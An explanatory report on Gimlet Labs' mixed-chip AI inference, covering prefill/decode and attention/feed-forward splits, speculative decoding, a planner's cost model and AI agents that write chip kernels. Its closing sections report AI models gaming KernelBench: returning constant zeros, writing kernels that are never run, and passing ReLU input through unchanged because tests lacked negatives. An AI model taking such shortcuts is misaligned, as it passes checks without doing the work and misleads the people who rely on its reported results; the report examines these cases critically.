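Gimlet says it works with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Arm, Cerebras and d-Matrix, which could mean anything from technical advice to large orders. More is public about its work with d-Matrix and Cerebras, which both make chips that rely heavily on SRAM.

Gimlet and d-Matrix ran a joint test in March 2026. Engineers connected a d-Matrix Corsair card directly to Nvidia B200 GPUs in the same rack at Gimlet's data center. They used a method called speculative decoding, in which the Corsair ran a small model that guessed several tokens ahead and the GPUs ran the large model that checked the guesses. At the time of the podcast, d-Matrix was the only partner with this type of chip that Gimlet's staff felt free to name. The staff described joint work on software and hardware but did not mention an order for a particular amount of equipment.

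The Cerebras agreement is much larger. Cerebras makes each of its processors from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many chips. Gimlet plans to deploy 100 megawatts of inference capacity on these processors and will be a launch partner for the newest Cerebras system, the CS-4, according to *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026). That article appeared on October 12, but Simplify lists a Yahoo Finance headline about the partnership dated September 28.

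The two companies had already been working with customers for several quarters, and their combined system is running in private deployments. But the 100 megawatts is still a plan, and Lagonsin does not give a completion date or say who will pay for the machines.

The companies also aim to deliver up to 3,000 tokens per second, compared with the hundreds that they say are typical of fast services today. At that speed, the 1,024-token answer that took about 13 seconds in the earlier example would take about a third of a second. Each token would take an average of a third of a millisecond, so even short delays between the Cerebras processors and the GPUs would matter. The companies do not name a model for this target, which would be far easier to reach with a small model than with the trillion-parameter models that Gimlet says it runs for frontier customers.

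## Why might one AI model run better on several kinds of chip?

Prefill needs far more arithmetic than decode for each byte read from memory. Engineers call this ratio of operations to bytes arithmetic intensity. Chips differ widely in arithmetic speed and memory speed, so a chip that suits one phase can be a poor choice for the other.

### Arithmetic intensity

A language model does most of its work by multiplying weights by the numbers that represent each token. Each weight takes part in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. If a weight occupies one byte, as it often does in current systems, then

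arithmetic intensity = 2 × the number of tokens that share one fetch of the weight.

Prefill with a 2,000-token prompt therefore performs 4,000 operations per byte, while decode for one user performs 2. Two-byte weights halve both figures, which is why *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts decode near 1.

Every chip has a ratio of the operations it can perform per second to the bytes it can read per second. Arithmetic is the bottleneck when the work requires more operations per byte than this ratio, and memory speed is the bottleneck when it requires fewer.

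Wei and colleagues measured the mismatch on the A100, an older Nvidia GPU. During prefill with a 4,000-token prompt, about 97% of the GPU's memory speed went unused. This waste is expensive because HBM accounts for 45% of the manufacturing cost of Nvidia's more recent B200. They instead ran prefill on chips from Tenstorrent, which use the cheaper memory found in gaming graphics cards, and kept the A100 for decode.

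Batching 64 users raises the intensity of decode from 2 to 128, but only for the weights, because users do not share KV caches.

### A GPU and an SRAM-based chip compared

Nvidia sells both a current GPU, the Rubin, and an SRAM-based chip, the Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit). The figures below come from Nvidia's specifications for the two chips, except the Groq 3's arithmetic speed, which comes from StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*. The last three rows are calculated from the others.

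| | Rubin GPU | Groq 3 LPU |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on one-byte numbers (operations per second) | 17.5 quadrillion | 1.2 quadrillion |
| Memory | 288 GB of HBM | 0.5 GB of SRAM |
| Memory speed | 19.2 TB per second | 150 TB per second |
| Operations per byte at which arithmetic and memory are in balance | about 910 | 8 |
| Tokens that must share each fetch to reach that balance | about 456 | 4 |
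| Time to read the whole memory once | 15 milliseconds | 3.3 microseconds |

Decode for one user, at 2 operations per byte, can use only about 0.2% of the Rubin's arithmetic capacity, but a quarter of the Groq 3's. During prefill of a 2,000-token prompt, arithmetic capacity limits both chips, and the Rubin has nearly 15 times as much.

The Groq 3 is a much smaller chip than the Rubin, so comparing them at equal power is fairer. Hadidi (2026), in *Should You Split Decode?*, estimates that a Rubin draws 1.8 kilowatts and a tray of eight Groq 3 chips draws 3 kilowatts. By those estimates, the Rubin has about three times the arithmetic speed and 120 times the memory of the Groq 3 per kilowatt, but the Groq 3 reads its memory about 37 times as fast.

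One Rubin has as much memory as 576 Groq 3 chips, and a full Groq rack has only 256. StorageReview calculates that most of the weights of DeepSeek R1, a large open model, would fill about five racks. Based on Hadidi's power estimate, those racks would draw about 480 kilowatts. Three Rubins have enough memory for the same weights and draw 5.4 kilowatts. The racks would be far faster, but an operator could justify them only if many users shared them or customers paid a high price for speed.

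Memory speed also matters less once it is this high. Nvidia reports that in a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, a Groq 3 system ran the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 at 3,431 tokens per second, or about 290 microseconds per token. Even with two-byte weights, the chips in one rack could in theory read the whole model in under 2 microseconds, so nearly all of the time must go to other things, such as exchanging results between chips.

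In *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators*, Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel (2026) measured the same contrast on older hardware. They ran Llama 2 7B, a small model, on one A100 and on a GroqRack of 72 first-generation Groq cards. The A100 read a 1,600-token prompt in about 0.1 seconds, while the GroqRack took 4.1 seconds. During decode for a single user, the GroqRack needed about 3 milliseconds per token and the A100 needed 12 to 14. But the A100 could batch requests, and with more than four at once it produced more tokens in total than the GroqRack.

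The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. The GroqRack had 72 chips against one, but its software processed the prompt one token at a time, which exaggerates its weakness in prefill. Its small memory was a real limit. The weights took up 12.6 of its 15.4 gigabytes and each request could need another 2, leaving no room for a second long request.

### Three ways to divide the work

An operator can combine the GPU's large memory with the SRAM chip's speed in several ways. Asgar et al. and Nvidia both describe the three in this table.

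| Split | Work on the GPU | Work on the SRAM-based chip | What crosses the network | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill and decode | Reads the prompt | Writes the answer | The KV cache, often gigabytes | Once per request |
| Attention and feed-forward | Reads the KV cache at each layer | Applies the feed-forward weights at each layer | Intermediate results, kilobytes per token | Twice per split layer, for every token |
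| Speculative decoding | Checks guesses with the large model | Guesses with a small model | The guessed tokens and the verdict, a few bytes per token | One round trip per check |

#### Prefill and decode

Two research systems from 2024, Splitwise and DistServe, established this approach, which *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) describes as the industry standard. When one GPU handled both phases, a long new prompt could delay the next token for everyone else using that GPU. DistServe ran the phases on separate groups of GPUs, which kept them from interfering with each other and let the operator size each group independently. Splitwise also used different kinds of GPU for the two phases.

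The main cost is sending the KV cache from one group to the other. For Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, Wei and colleagues put the cache for an 8,000-token prompt at about 2 gigabytes. A network rated at 100 gigabits per second delivers about 10 gigabytes per second in practice, so the transfer takes

2 GB ÷ 10 GB per second = 0.2 seconds.

Storing the cache in one-byte instead of two-byte numbers would halve this. The system can also hide most of the delay by sending each layer's part of the cache while the GPU works on later layers. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), the serving system Mooncake does this, while a common add-on for vLLM waits for prefill to finish, which adds the full transfer time to the user's wait for the first token.

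Whether the transfer is worthwhile depends mostly on the length of the answer. Usami and colleagues express the condition as

prompt tokens × transfer time per token < answer tokens × time saved per token.

On a slower network of 25 gigabits per second, they estimate that Llama 2's cache takes 0.21 milliseconds to send per prompt token. Moving decode from the A100 to the GroqRack saves roughly 10 milliseconds per answer token. A 2,000-token prompt therefore costs 0.42 seconds, which the faster decode recovers after about 40 to 50 tokens. Most answers are longer than that, but a system that reads a long document and replies "yes" or "no" would lose time. (They measured each machine separately and modeled the link between them.)

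Agents make the transfers more frequent. Each step of an agent's task is a new request with a longer context, and some systems send the full cache every time. On such a system, an agent that made 50 calls with the 2-gigabyte cache above would transfer 100 gigabytes.

However, newer models produce much smaller caches. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, measured how fast eight GPUs produce cache data when reading 32,000-token prompts. MiniMax-M2.5, which uses full attention in every layer, produced 60 gigabits per second, while MiMo-V2-Flash, which uses it in only one layer in six, produced less than 5. With models like MiMo-V2-Flash, prefill and decode could run in different buildings, so Gimlet's practice of placing different chips side by side would matter less for splitting these two stages.

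Asgar and colleagues say that splitting prefill from decode gives the lowest delay of the three methods. This makes sense because all of decode then runs on the fast chip. But that chip must hold all the weights and every active user's cache, which is hard to do in SRAM.

#### Attention and feed-forward layers

A language model has dozens of layers, and each has two main steps. In the attention step, the model combines the current token with information from earlier ones, which it reads from the KV cache. In the feed-forward step, it processes each token separately, using weights that are the same for every user.

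*OpWeave* (2026) notes that the steps therefore respond differently to batching. Only the feed-forward step does more computation per memory fetch as users are added. Feed-forward weights make up 95% to 99% of the size of the open models that StorageReview examined, and they stay the same size regardless of context length. An operator can put them on a fixed number of SRAM-based chips and leave the growing caches to GPUs, which have far more memory.

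Many large models need very large batches to make full use of a GPU's arithmetic capacity. DeepSeek-V3 divides most of its feed-forward layers into 256 "experts" and sends each token to only 8 of them, so each expert receives an average of one token in 32. The system would have to process about 14,600 tokens at once for each expert to receive an average of 456, the balance point for a Rubin. One group of attention chips may not have enough memory for that many users' caches, but several groups can share a single pool of feed-forward chips.

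The drawback is how often the chips must communicate. Hadidi counts 116 crossings per token for DeepSeek-V3, two for each of the 58 layers that contain experts. Each crossing carries 7,168 numbers per token, or about 7 kilobytes at one byte each, which takes less than a microsecond to send at 10 gigabytes per second. But each transfer also has a fixed delay, which Hadidi estimates at 4 microseconds on an ordinary network between machines. Over all the crossings, this adds up to

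116 × 4 microseconds = 0.46 milliseconds per token.

Gimlet and Cerebras have announced a target of 3,000 tokens per second, which allows a third of a millisecond per token. They haven't said which split they would use. To reach that speed with this split on a model like DeepSeek-V3, they would need a much faster link or a way to produce several tokens per pass.

Operators can keep the chips busy during these delays by dividing users into small groups, called microbatches, and working on one while another's data is in transit. If each step takes 10 microseconds per microbatch and each crossing takes 4, a round trip of two steps and two crossings takes 28 microseconds. With a single microbatch, the attention chips work only 36% of the time. With two they work 71% of the time, and with three they work continuously. Each user still waits for the full round trip at every layer, so microbatching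 restores throughput without making any one answer faster.

The balance between attention and feed-forward also shifts as answers grow longer. The caches grow, so attention takes more time, while feed-forward takes the same time. *Analytical Provisioning for Attention-FFN Disaggregated LLM Serving under Stochastic Workloads* (2026) describes how this leaves gaps in the schedule and chips idle.

It is uncertain whether the split is worth the trouble. ByteDance reports using it in production on nearly 10,000 GPUs, which suggests the company finds it worthwhile. But Hadidi modeled the split for four types of future AI model and found no reliable advantage over separating only prefill from decode under the same power budget. With one kind of chip throughout, the results ranged from 10% worse to 8% better, and allowing different chips for each step changed little. FastAFD, a system that uses the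 split, had a measured gain of 35% to 45% in decode throughput per GPU, but in Hadidi's model this became a 6% loss when both designs used their best layout on the same number of GPUs.

Hadidi's main comparison is less relevant to the combination that interests Gimlet. It was limited to 128 kilowatts, too little to power enough SRAM-based chips to hold the models' feed-forward weights, so the best designs used GPUs and similar chips with large memories. A company planning 100 megawatts could power enough SRAM-based chips, but it would still have to show that they earn back their cost.

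#### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding avoids most of the memory problem because only a small model has to fit in SRAM. A tray of eight Groq 3 chips holds 4 gigabytes, enough for a model of about 3 billion parameters at one byte each, with some room for its KV cache. The GPUs keep the large model and its cache. Gimlet and d-Matrix divided the work this way in their joint test, and researchers had earlier paired GPUs with reprogrammable chips (FPGAs), according to *HeteroReason* (2026).

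The large model checks all the guesses in one pass, much as it would process a short prompt. The system keeps the guesses before the first one the large model rejects. The large model then replaces the rejected guess with its own token, or adds one more token if it accepted every guess, so each check yields at least one token. The standard acceptance rule preserves the large model's own probabilities, so a weak small model slows the answer without lowering its quality.

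Let *a* be the chance that each guess is accepted and *k* the number of guesses. The first guess adds a token with probability *a*, the second adds one only if both are accepted, with probability *a*², and so on. Adding the guaranteed token gives

expected tokens per check = 1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a).

The speed is this divided by the time for one check plus *k* guesses. The table assumes an 80% chance of acceptance and a 10-millisecond check. Without guessing, the large model would produce 100 tokens per second.

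| Time per guess | Speed with 5 guesses | Speed with 20 guesses | Best number of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 246 tokens per second | 165 | 6 (247 tokens per second) |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 351 | 413 | 14 (423 tokens per second) |

A faster guessing chip therefore makes longer runs of guesses worthwhile. When each guess takes a millisecond, 20 of them take twice as long as the check, and most of the later ones are wasted because an earlier guess has already failed. A chip ten times faster makes the same 20 guesses in a fifth of the time the check takes, so the later ones are worth making even if the chance of using them is small.

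However, with an 80% acceptance rate, a check yields at most five tokens on average, so the speed cannot exceed 500 tokens per second, no matter how fast the guessing chip is. Near that limit, a more accurate small model would help more than a faster chip. Raising the acceptance rate to 90%, with 14 guesses of 0.1 milliseconds, increases the speed from 423 to about 697 tokens per second. Lynley (2026) also says in *How speculative decoding supercharged AI inference in disaggregated pipelines*, a post for d-Matrix, that better small models speed up the whole system. D-Matrix sells chips for this purpose, but the arithmetic supports the claim.

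The formula makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Every guess has the same chance of acceptance, regardless of the others. In practice some text is much easier to predict, and accuracy often falls further ahead.
- Checking 20 guesses takes as long as checking 5. This holds only while the GPU has arithmetic to spare. With 64 users and 5 guesses each, a check processes 384 tokens, below the Rubin's balance point of about 456. With 20 guesses it processes 1,344, and the check slows down. In models with experts, extra guesses can also require the GPU to read more weights.
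- The network adds no delay. A round trip of 1 millisecond per check would reduce the best speed from 423 to about 389 tokens per second, which is a modest loss compared with the effect of 116 crossings per token.
- Guessing and checking take turns. With five guesses of 1 millisecond, the large model is idle for a third of each cycle unless it has other users to serve. *Cannot Wait to Verify* (2026) proposes a faster way to run the small model in order to shorten this wait.

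Speculative decoding also helps less as the large model gets faster. A single guess saves time only if it takes less than *a* times as long as the check. If a check took 1 millisecond instead of 10, a 1-millisecond guess would always lose time. *Towards Green Text Generation* (2026) reports this effect in experiments where a separate guessing model sped up a slow checker but became a net loss once the checker used a KV cache. Very fast SRAM-based chips keep the method useful for longer, but any improvement to the GPUs reduces the benefit of adding those chips.

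### The costs of splitting

All three methods add equipment and communication, and on a small scale this overhead can outweigh the gain. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) notes that separating prefill from decode can be counterproductive with only a few machines and helps less with small models. Mixing chips has a similar limit. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a combination of Tenstorrent chips and an A100 handled up to 3.2 times as many requests as the best alternative when the model had 14 billion parameters. With a 4-billion-parameter model and short prompts, it handled 24 requests per second, while a pair of A100s that split the phases handled 45.6. A single A100 could already process those prompts in tens of milliseconds, so the other chips could improve little.

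#### Idle chips

Specialized chips are harder to keep busy when demand changes. Suppose each request needs one second on a prefill chip and one on a decode chip, and an operator has 10 of each, so the system handles 10 requests per second. If prompts become twice as long, each request needs about two seconds of prefill, so the system handles only 5 per second and half of the decode chips are idle. Twenty interchangeable chips of the same speed could handle 6.7 per second, a third more. The specialized chips would have to be at least a third better to make up for this.

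GPUs can run both prefill and decode, so they are an exception to the argument in *Prefill-as-a-Service* that a chip specialized for one phase cannot serve the other, which leaves capacity unused. Usami and colleagues suggest sending decode work to GPUs when the decode chips are full, and Asgar and colleagues say that Gimlet's software similarly moves work to other available hardware. But a customer who has paid for very fast tokens may get slower ones when decode moves to a GPU, and SRAM-based chips are much less suitable for taking on extra prefill.

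The longer-term risk is that models change after the operator has bought the chips. In Hadidi's model, operators who committed to hardware early and kept the original arrangement of work lost a median of 36% of the throughput that a better choice would have given. Rearranging the work on the same chips cut the loss to 9%. If that is roughly right, software that can reassign work is very valuable to anyone who owns mixed hardware, though it can't remove the risk completely.

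#### More kinds of failure

A request that uses two systems fails if either one does. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both work only 99.8% of the time, so the expected downtime roughly doubles. A failure in the middle of an answer can also destroy the KV cache, and then the system has to process the prompt again or fetch a saved copy of the cache.

Cerebras runs its own service across GPUs and its wafer-sized processors. The main engineering problems include handling failures without interrupting answers and debugging requests that move between different chips, according to *Inside the Disaggregated Architecture Serving LLM Inference* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), the abstract of a talk by Cerebras's Nancy Zheng. An engineer investigating a slow answer may have to examine two makers' hardware and software, as well as the network between them.

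#### Different number formats

Chips from different makers often store numbers in different formats. Each chip runs fastest with its own compact format, and these formats vary even between generations from the same maker. In Wei and colleagues' system, the Tenstorrent chips stored the KV cache in a one-byte format arranged in square tiles, while the A100's software was written for two-byte numbers arranged in rows.

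Converting the cache before sending it would have doubled the data sent over the network, so Wei and colleagues sent it unchanged and converted it on the A100, using circuits that are mostly idle during decode. A straightforward conversion took 72 milliseconds per request, and their optimized version took about 1.5. They found no measurable loss in answer quality.

The problem is worse when attention and feed-forward run on different chips, because the system may have to convert data at every layer. Speculative decoding largely avoids it because the chips exchange only tokens, but both models must divide text into tokens the same way. Wei and colleagues wrote their conversion code for one pair of chips, and another pair with different formats would need its own version.

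## How does Gimlet's software divide a model and make it run on each chip?

Gimlet's software turns a customer's model into a graph of operations, cuts the graph into pieces and compiles each piece for the chip that will run it. *Efficient and Scalable Agentic AI with Heterogeneous Systems* (Asgar, Nguyen and Katti, July 2025) gives the fullest public account of how such a system could work. It proposes a design and a mathematical method for assigning work to chips, but the researchers were still validating the whole system at the time. Gimlet's staff have since described what the company runs for customers, but only in outline.

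### From code to running pieces

Gimlet's software first traces a model written in PyTorch, recording each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and which later operations use its result. This produces a graph in which each node is an operation and each line is data passing from one operation to the next. The graph shows which operations can run at the same time, and how much data would have to cross the network if two of them ran on different chips.

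A whole agent can also become one graph. In an example from Asgar and colleagues, a voice assistant converts speech to text, passes it to a language model, searches the web if the model needs more information, and converts the answer back to speech. Their planner put everything except the language model on ordinary processors (CPUs), because the other steps need little computing. Serrino told Sekar and Lyons that Gimlet's system handles one model, several models or a model with tools the same way once they are in graph form. Gimlet prefers to run tools in the same data center as the model. Today's coding agents often run them on the user's laptop, so every file lookup has to cross the internet.

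Next, the software chooses where to divide the model by balancing the benefit of smaller pieces against the extra data transfers. The 2025 design uses MLIR, a compiler framework that can represent the same program at several levels of detail. At the highest level, a call to a language model is a single step. The compiler can split that step into prefill and decode, or further into individual experts, and it estimates the resources each piece needs.

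After assigning a piece of the model to a chip, the software translates that piece into code for the chip. Serrino said that Gimlet uses each chipmaker's own tools where it can, such as Nvidia's TensorRT, which prepares trained models to run quickly on Nvidia GPUs. Gimlet therefore doesn't have to write a complete set of software for every chip, but it depends on tools that may be immature for a new chip. SiliconANGLE reports that Gimlet adds its own compiler, which applies both general and chip-specific improvements, and AI agents that try different ways of writing the code.

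The 2025 design separates slow decisions from fast ones while the system is running. A planner uses demand to assign pieces to chips. A router sends each request to a machine that already has the right model and, if possible, the KV cache from earlier in the conversation. The separation is necessary because moving a piece takes time. Copying 70 gigabytes of weights over a network at 10 gigabytes per second takes 7 seconds, so the system can handle a sudden rise in demand only with chips that already hold the weights.

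| Step | Proposed in July 2025 | Gimlet's description in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Represent a whole agent as a graph in MLIR | Trace PyTorch code into a graph |
| Cut | Break large steps into smaller ones and estimate the resources each needs | Find the best split points, allowing for the cost of transfers |
| Assign | Minimize total cost, subject to limits on time and capacity | A scheduler matches pieces to chips, by a method Gimlet has not described |
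| Compile | Translate each piece for its chip, through TensorRT or similar tools | Use the makers' tools, Gimlet's own compiler and AI agents |
| Run | A slow planner, a fast router and a manager for KV caches | Move work to other available hardware when necessary |

The two columns match closely, which suggests that Gimlet built something like the 2025 design. In October 2025, Gimlet Labs' *Designing infrastructure for running efficient AI workloads* still described the planner, scheduler and compiler as parts that such a system should have. It also described the assignment of work to chips as "never static," but Gimlet has not published measurements of how quickly its scheduler responds to a change in demand or how much it improves on a fixed assignment.

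### How the planner compares chips

The planner in the 2025 design estimates how long each task would take on each type of chip:

t = max(θ ÷ p) + l + d + δ

Here θ is the amount of a resource that the task needs, such as arithmetic operations or bytes read from memory, and p is the rate at which the chip supplies it. The planner divides θ by p to get a time for each resource and keeps the longest, since the slowest resource limits the task's speed. It then adds a fixed delay (l), the time to transfer data between chips (d) and the time that chips working in parallel spend waiting for each other (δ).

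Take one decode step for a single user, on a model with 70 billion one-byte weights. Asgar and colleagues list the H100's memory speed as 3,350 gigabytes per second, so reading the weights takes

70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second = 21 milliseconds.

The arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds, so the planner would use 21 milliseconds plus the delays. On a B200, which reads 8,000 gigabytes per second, the 21 milliseconds would fall to about 9. Like the earlier throughput estimates, these times are for a chip running at its theoretical peak, but a planner can use measured times instead, as the paper suggests.

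The estimates also depend on accurate specifications. The paper's hardware table lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second and gives its figures as dense computation, in which the chip skips no zeros. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* gives the H100's limit as about 990 trillion. The higher number is probably Nvidia's figure for sparse computation. This error would not affect the decode example, where memory is the limit, but it would make the H100 look twice as fast at 16-bit prefill as it is.

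For transfers, the paper estimates the network speed that each chip needs by dividing the size of the KV cache by the time allowed and the number of chips sharing the work. A 32,000-token prompt on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, produces a cache of about 5.4 gigabytes in one-byte numbers. If eight decode chips had to receive it within 20 milliseconds, the paper's limit between tokens, each would need

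5.4 GB ÷ (0.02 seconds × 8) = about 34 GB per second,

or roughly 270 gigabits per second. That falls within the 200 to 400 gigabits that the paper considers sufficient. However, it is the peak for a single request, and the requirement grows with every request that arrives in the same batch.

The planner also gives each assignment a cost, C, by charging a price for each unit of resource the task uses and adding a penalty for transfers. It then chooses assignments to minimize

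Σ (x × C) + λ × Σ s,

where x is the share of a task that goes to a given type of chip, s is how far the task overruns its time limit, and λ is the penalty for each millisecond of overrun. With a very large λ, the planner never accepts a late answer if it can avoid one. The shares of each task must add up to 1, and the work assigned to each type of chip must fit within its capacity.

### A worked example, with two slips

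Asgar and colleagues illustrate this with an example that uses hypothetical times and prices. A request has a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, and the time limit is 120 milliseconds. The operator has a fast, expensive type of chip and a slower, cheaper one.

| Task | Time on fast chip | Time on cheap chip | Price per token on fast chip | Price per token on cheap chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
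| Prefill | 80 ms | 130 ms | $0.0008 | $0.00005 |
| Decode | 25 ms | 30 ms | $0.0006 | $0.00002 |

Moving the KV cache from the fast chip to the cheap one takes 10 milliseconds and costs $0.000005 per prompt token.

The paper's calculations do not match its own price table. They use $0.00008 and $0.00006 per token for the fast chip, a tenth of the listed prices. The paper also gives the cost of running everything on the cheap chip as $0.07, although its own sum comes to $0.06:

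1,000 × $0.00005 + 500 × $0.00002 = $0.05 + $0.01 = $0.06.

The next table works out all three options with both sets of prices.

| Option | Total time | Cost at the prices in the calculations | Cost at the prices in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything on the fast chip | 80 + 25 = 105 ms | $0.11 | $1.10 |
| B: prefill on the fast chip, decode on the cheap one | 80 + 10 + 30 = 120 ms | $0.095 | $0.815 |
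| C: everything on the cheap chip | 130 + 30 = 160 ms | $0.06 | $0.06 |

The paper's conclusion survives. Option C is cheapest but too slow, and B is cheaper than A with either set of prices. The slip does change the size of the saving, which is 14% at the lower prices and 26% at the higher ones. (The remaining combination, with prefill on the cheap chip and decode on the fast one, takes 155 milliseconds even before the transfer.)

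But B meets the limit exactly. If the transfer took 11 milliseconds instead of 10, B would be late and the planner would have to choose A. A real planner would therefore need a safety margin, or a λ low enough to allow slightly late answers.

The decode times are also hard to take literally. Writing 500 tokens in 25 milliseconds means 20,000 tokens per second for one user, far beyond what these chips can do with a large model. The figures make more sense as times per token. In that case, the totals measure the wait for the first two tokens, and the full answer takes about 12.5 seconds to write on the fast chip and 15 on the cheap one. The 120-millisecond limit would not cover those extra 2.5 seconds, so the operator would need a second limit on the time per token. The paper sets one of 20 milliseconds when it compares real chips.

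The example also shows two gaps in the general method. First, the method applies the time limit to each task separately, while the example applies it to prefill and decode together. An agent that ran five 100-millisecond tasks in a row would meet the limit as written, even though the user would wait half a second. Second, the formula gives decode on the cheap chip a single transfer time, but that time depends on where prefill ran. In the example, it is 10 milliseconds in option B and zero in option C. A planner can account for both total time and where prefill ran, but the problem becomes harder to solve.

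### When a task cannot be divided

If the planner can divide tasks freely between chips and transfer times are fixed, the basic problem is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. Standard software can therefore find the best solution quickly, even for a large graph.

In most systems, though, a task has to go wholly to one type of chip, so x must be 0 or 1. The planner can no longer adjust x in small steps and has to search through combinations. Two tasks and two types of chip give 4 combinations, but 20 tasks and four types give 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion. Solvers can rule out most of these without checking each one, but they may take a long time to prove that they have found the best combination.

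A plan that divides a task between chips may also meet a time limit only on average. Suppose the limit in the worked example were 140 milliseconds. If each task had to run on one type of chip, option B would still be the best choice, at $0.095 using the lower prices. If the planner could divide prefill, it would put half on each type of chip, for an average time of 140 milliseconds and an average cost of $0.0775, which is 18% less. But each request's prefill runs in one place, so half of the requests would follow option B and half would follow option C. Users whose requests followed option C would wait 160 milliseconds, which is over the limit.

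Gimlet hasn't disclosed how its current scheduler handles this. With only a few kinds of chip and a few large pieces, it could test every combination, and the simulations its staff run for large customers may do roughly that.

### How AI agents write code for each chip

A kernel is a program that carries out an operation on a particular chip. Engineers have to design a fast kernel around that chip's memory and arithmetic units, and the chipmaker's tools do not always provide one for every operation. Engineers usually write kernels for Nvidia GPUs in Nvidia's CUDA language, but far fewer people have the same skill with other makers' chips. Running every model on every chip would require a great many kernels, so Gimlet uses AI agents to write some of them.

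It calls its system KForge. An early version, which *KForge* (2025) describes, wrote kernels for Nvidia and Apple chips. Sereda, Bartan and colleagues (2026), in *KForge*, describe a later version that also covers AMD and Intel. It works in a loop:

1. One agent receives a piece of PyTorch code and writes a kernel to replace it.
2. The system compiles the kernel, runs it and compares its output with PyTorch's. If anything fails, the agent receives the error and tries again.
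3. Once the kernel is correct, a second agent studies measurements of how it uses the chip and recommends a single change.
4. The first agent rewrites the kernel, and the system tests and times the new version.

Gimlet uses the second agent because the measurements are long and mostly irrelevant, and language models often miss important details in long inputs. Gimlet Labs' *Speeding up PyTorch inference on Apple devices with AI-generated Metal kernels* explains that the measurements for Apple chips were hard to extract automatically, so the company wrote a script that clicked through Apple's software and took screenshots for the agent to read.

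Many of the improvements come from fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel. If three operations in a row each read and write a one-gigabyte array, the chip moves 6 gigabytes. A fused kernel reads the array once, does all three operations and writes the result once, so the chip moves only 2 gigabytes.

### Gimlet's results in 2025

Gimlet tested its agents on KernelBench, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's public set of 250 PyTorch tasks, which range from single operations to complete models. A kernel counts as correct if its output matches PyTorch's on random inputs, and its score is how much faster it runs than PyTorch's version.

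| Chip | Version of KernelBench | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Apple M4 Max | v0 | 1.87 times |
| Apple M4 Max | v0.1 | 1.24 times |
| Nvidia H100 | v0 | about 1.8 times |

(The Apple post gives 1.24 in its summary but 1.22 in the text. AI Engineer, in notes on a talk by Serrino, gives 24% to 25%.)

Version 0 exaggerated speedups because many of its tasks were tiny. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found dozens that ran in microseconds on an H100, so the fixed time to launch a kernel could exceed its computing time. Suppose each launch takes 5 microseconds, and a task uses three kernels that each compute for 1 microsecond. The task takes 18 microseconds. Fusing the three kernels into one cuts that to 8, a speedup of 2.25 times. If each kernel computes for 1,000 microseconds instead, saving two launches makes almost no difference. For v0.1, the lab resized its simpler tasks to run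 for 1 to 15 milliseconds. The running time of one basic operation rose from 0.013 milliseconds to nearly 7.

Some v0 tasks also had trivial answers. One always produced zeros, so OpenAI's o3 model wrote a program that simply returned them, about 9,000 times faster than the original. Gimlet excluded four such cases from its Apple average. The company now calls the v0.1 result more accurate. The H100 result comes from v0, so it would probably be lower on v0.1 too.

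Gimlet's averaging method also raises its reported speedups. If a generated kernel was wrong or slower than PyTorch, Gimlet counted the speedup as 1, because a real system could fall back on the original code. This is a fair way to estimate what a customer would gain, but the average doesn't show how often the kernels failed. For example, if one kernel doubles the speed and another halves it, the geometric mean, which Gimlet uses, is 1 without the fallback and 1.41 with it.

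Gimlet also kept the fastest of many attempts. GPT-5, the best single model on the Apple tasks, achieved an average speedup of about 1.2 times. Taking the best result from eight models raised the average to 1.31, and adding CUDA examples and performance measurements raised it to 1.87. The median was only 1.35, and Gimlet Labs acknowledged that some speedups of 10 to 100 times were probably measurement noise on very small tasks.

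One showcase example is doubtful. Gimlet credits GPT-5 with making a model called Mamba 2 run 4.65 times faster, mainly by fusing kernels. The published program contains kernels for Apple's chip but never runs them. It performs every step in ordinary PyTorch, as GPT-5's comments in the code confirm. The speedup may still be real, since rearranging PyTorch operations can save time, but if Gimlet timed that version, the new kernels did not contribute to it. The Stanford lab lists writing a kernel and then not using it among the common ways of gaming KernelBench.

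Gimlet Labs' *Benchmarking AI-generated CUDA kernels on an H100* used a tougher baseline for each task, the faster of PyTorch's standard mode and its built-in compiler. Speedups averaged 2.3 times on the simplest tasks and 1.4 times on complete models. But at least one generated kernel gained speed by turning on tensor cores, the H100's special circuits for matrix multiplication. PyTorch users can do the same for ordinary 32-bit work with one line of code, which Gimlet's published timing program does not include. Part of the 1.8-fold speedup may therefore come from a baseline that was slower than necessary.

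### AI-written kernels in 2026

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much that setting matters. They asked seven models to write kernels for an Nvidia H200, without feedback, and kept the best of five attempts at each task. Under the usual rules, the best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. With tensor cores turned on for PyTorch and stricter tests of correctness, it averaged 0.88 times, so its kernels were slower on average than the PyTorch code they were meant to replace.

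The stricter tests caught some kernels that worked only on the benchmark's inputs. The ReLU operation, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged and scored a 374-fold speedup. Gimlet checked its Apple kernels on 100 random inputs, but such a check will miss this kind of shortcut if all the inputs come from the same range. Sereda and colleagues list testing on more varied inputs as future work.

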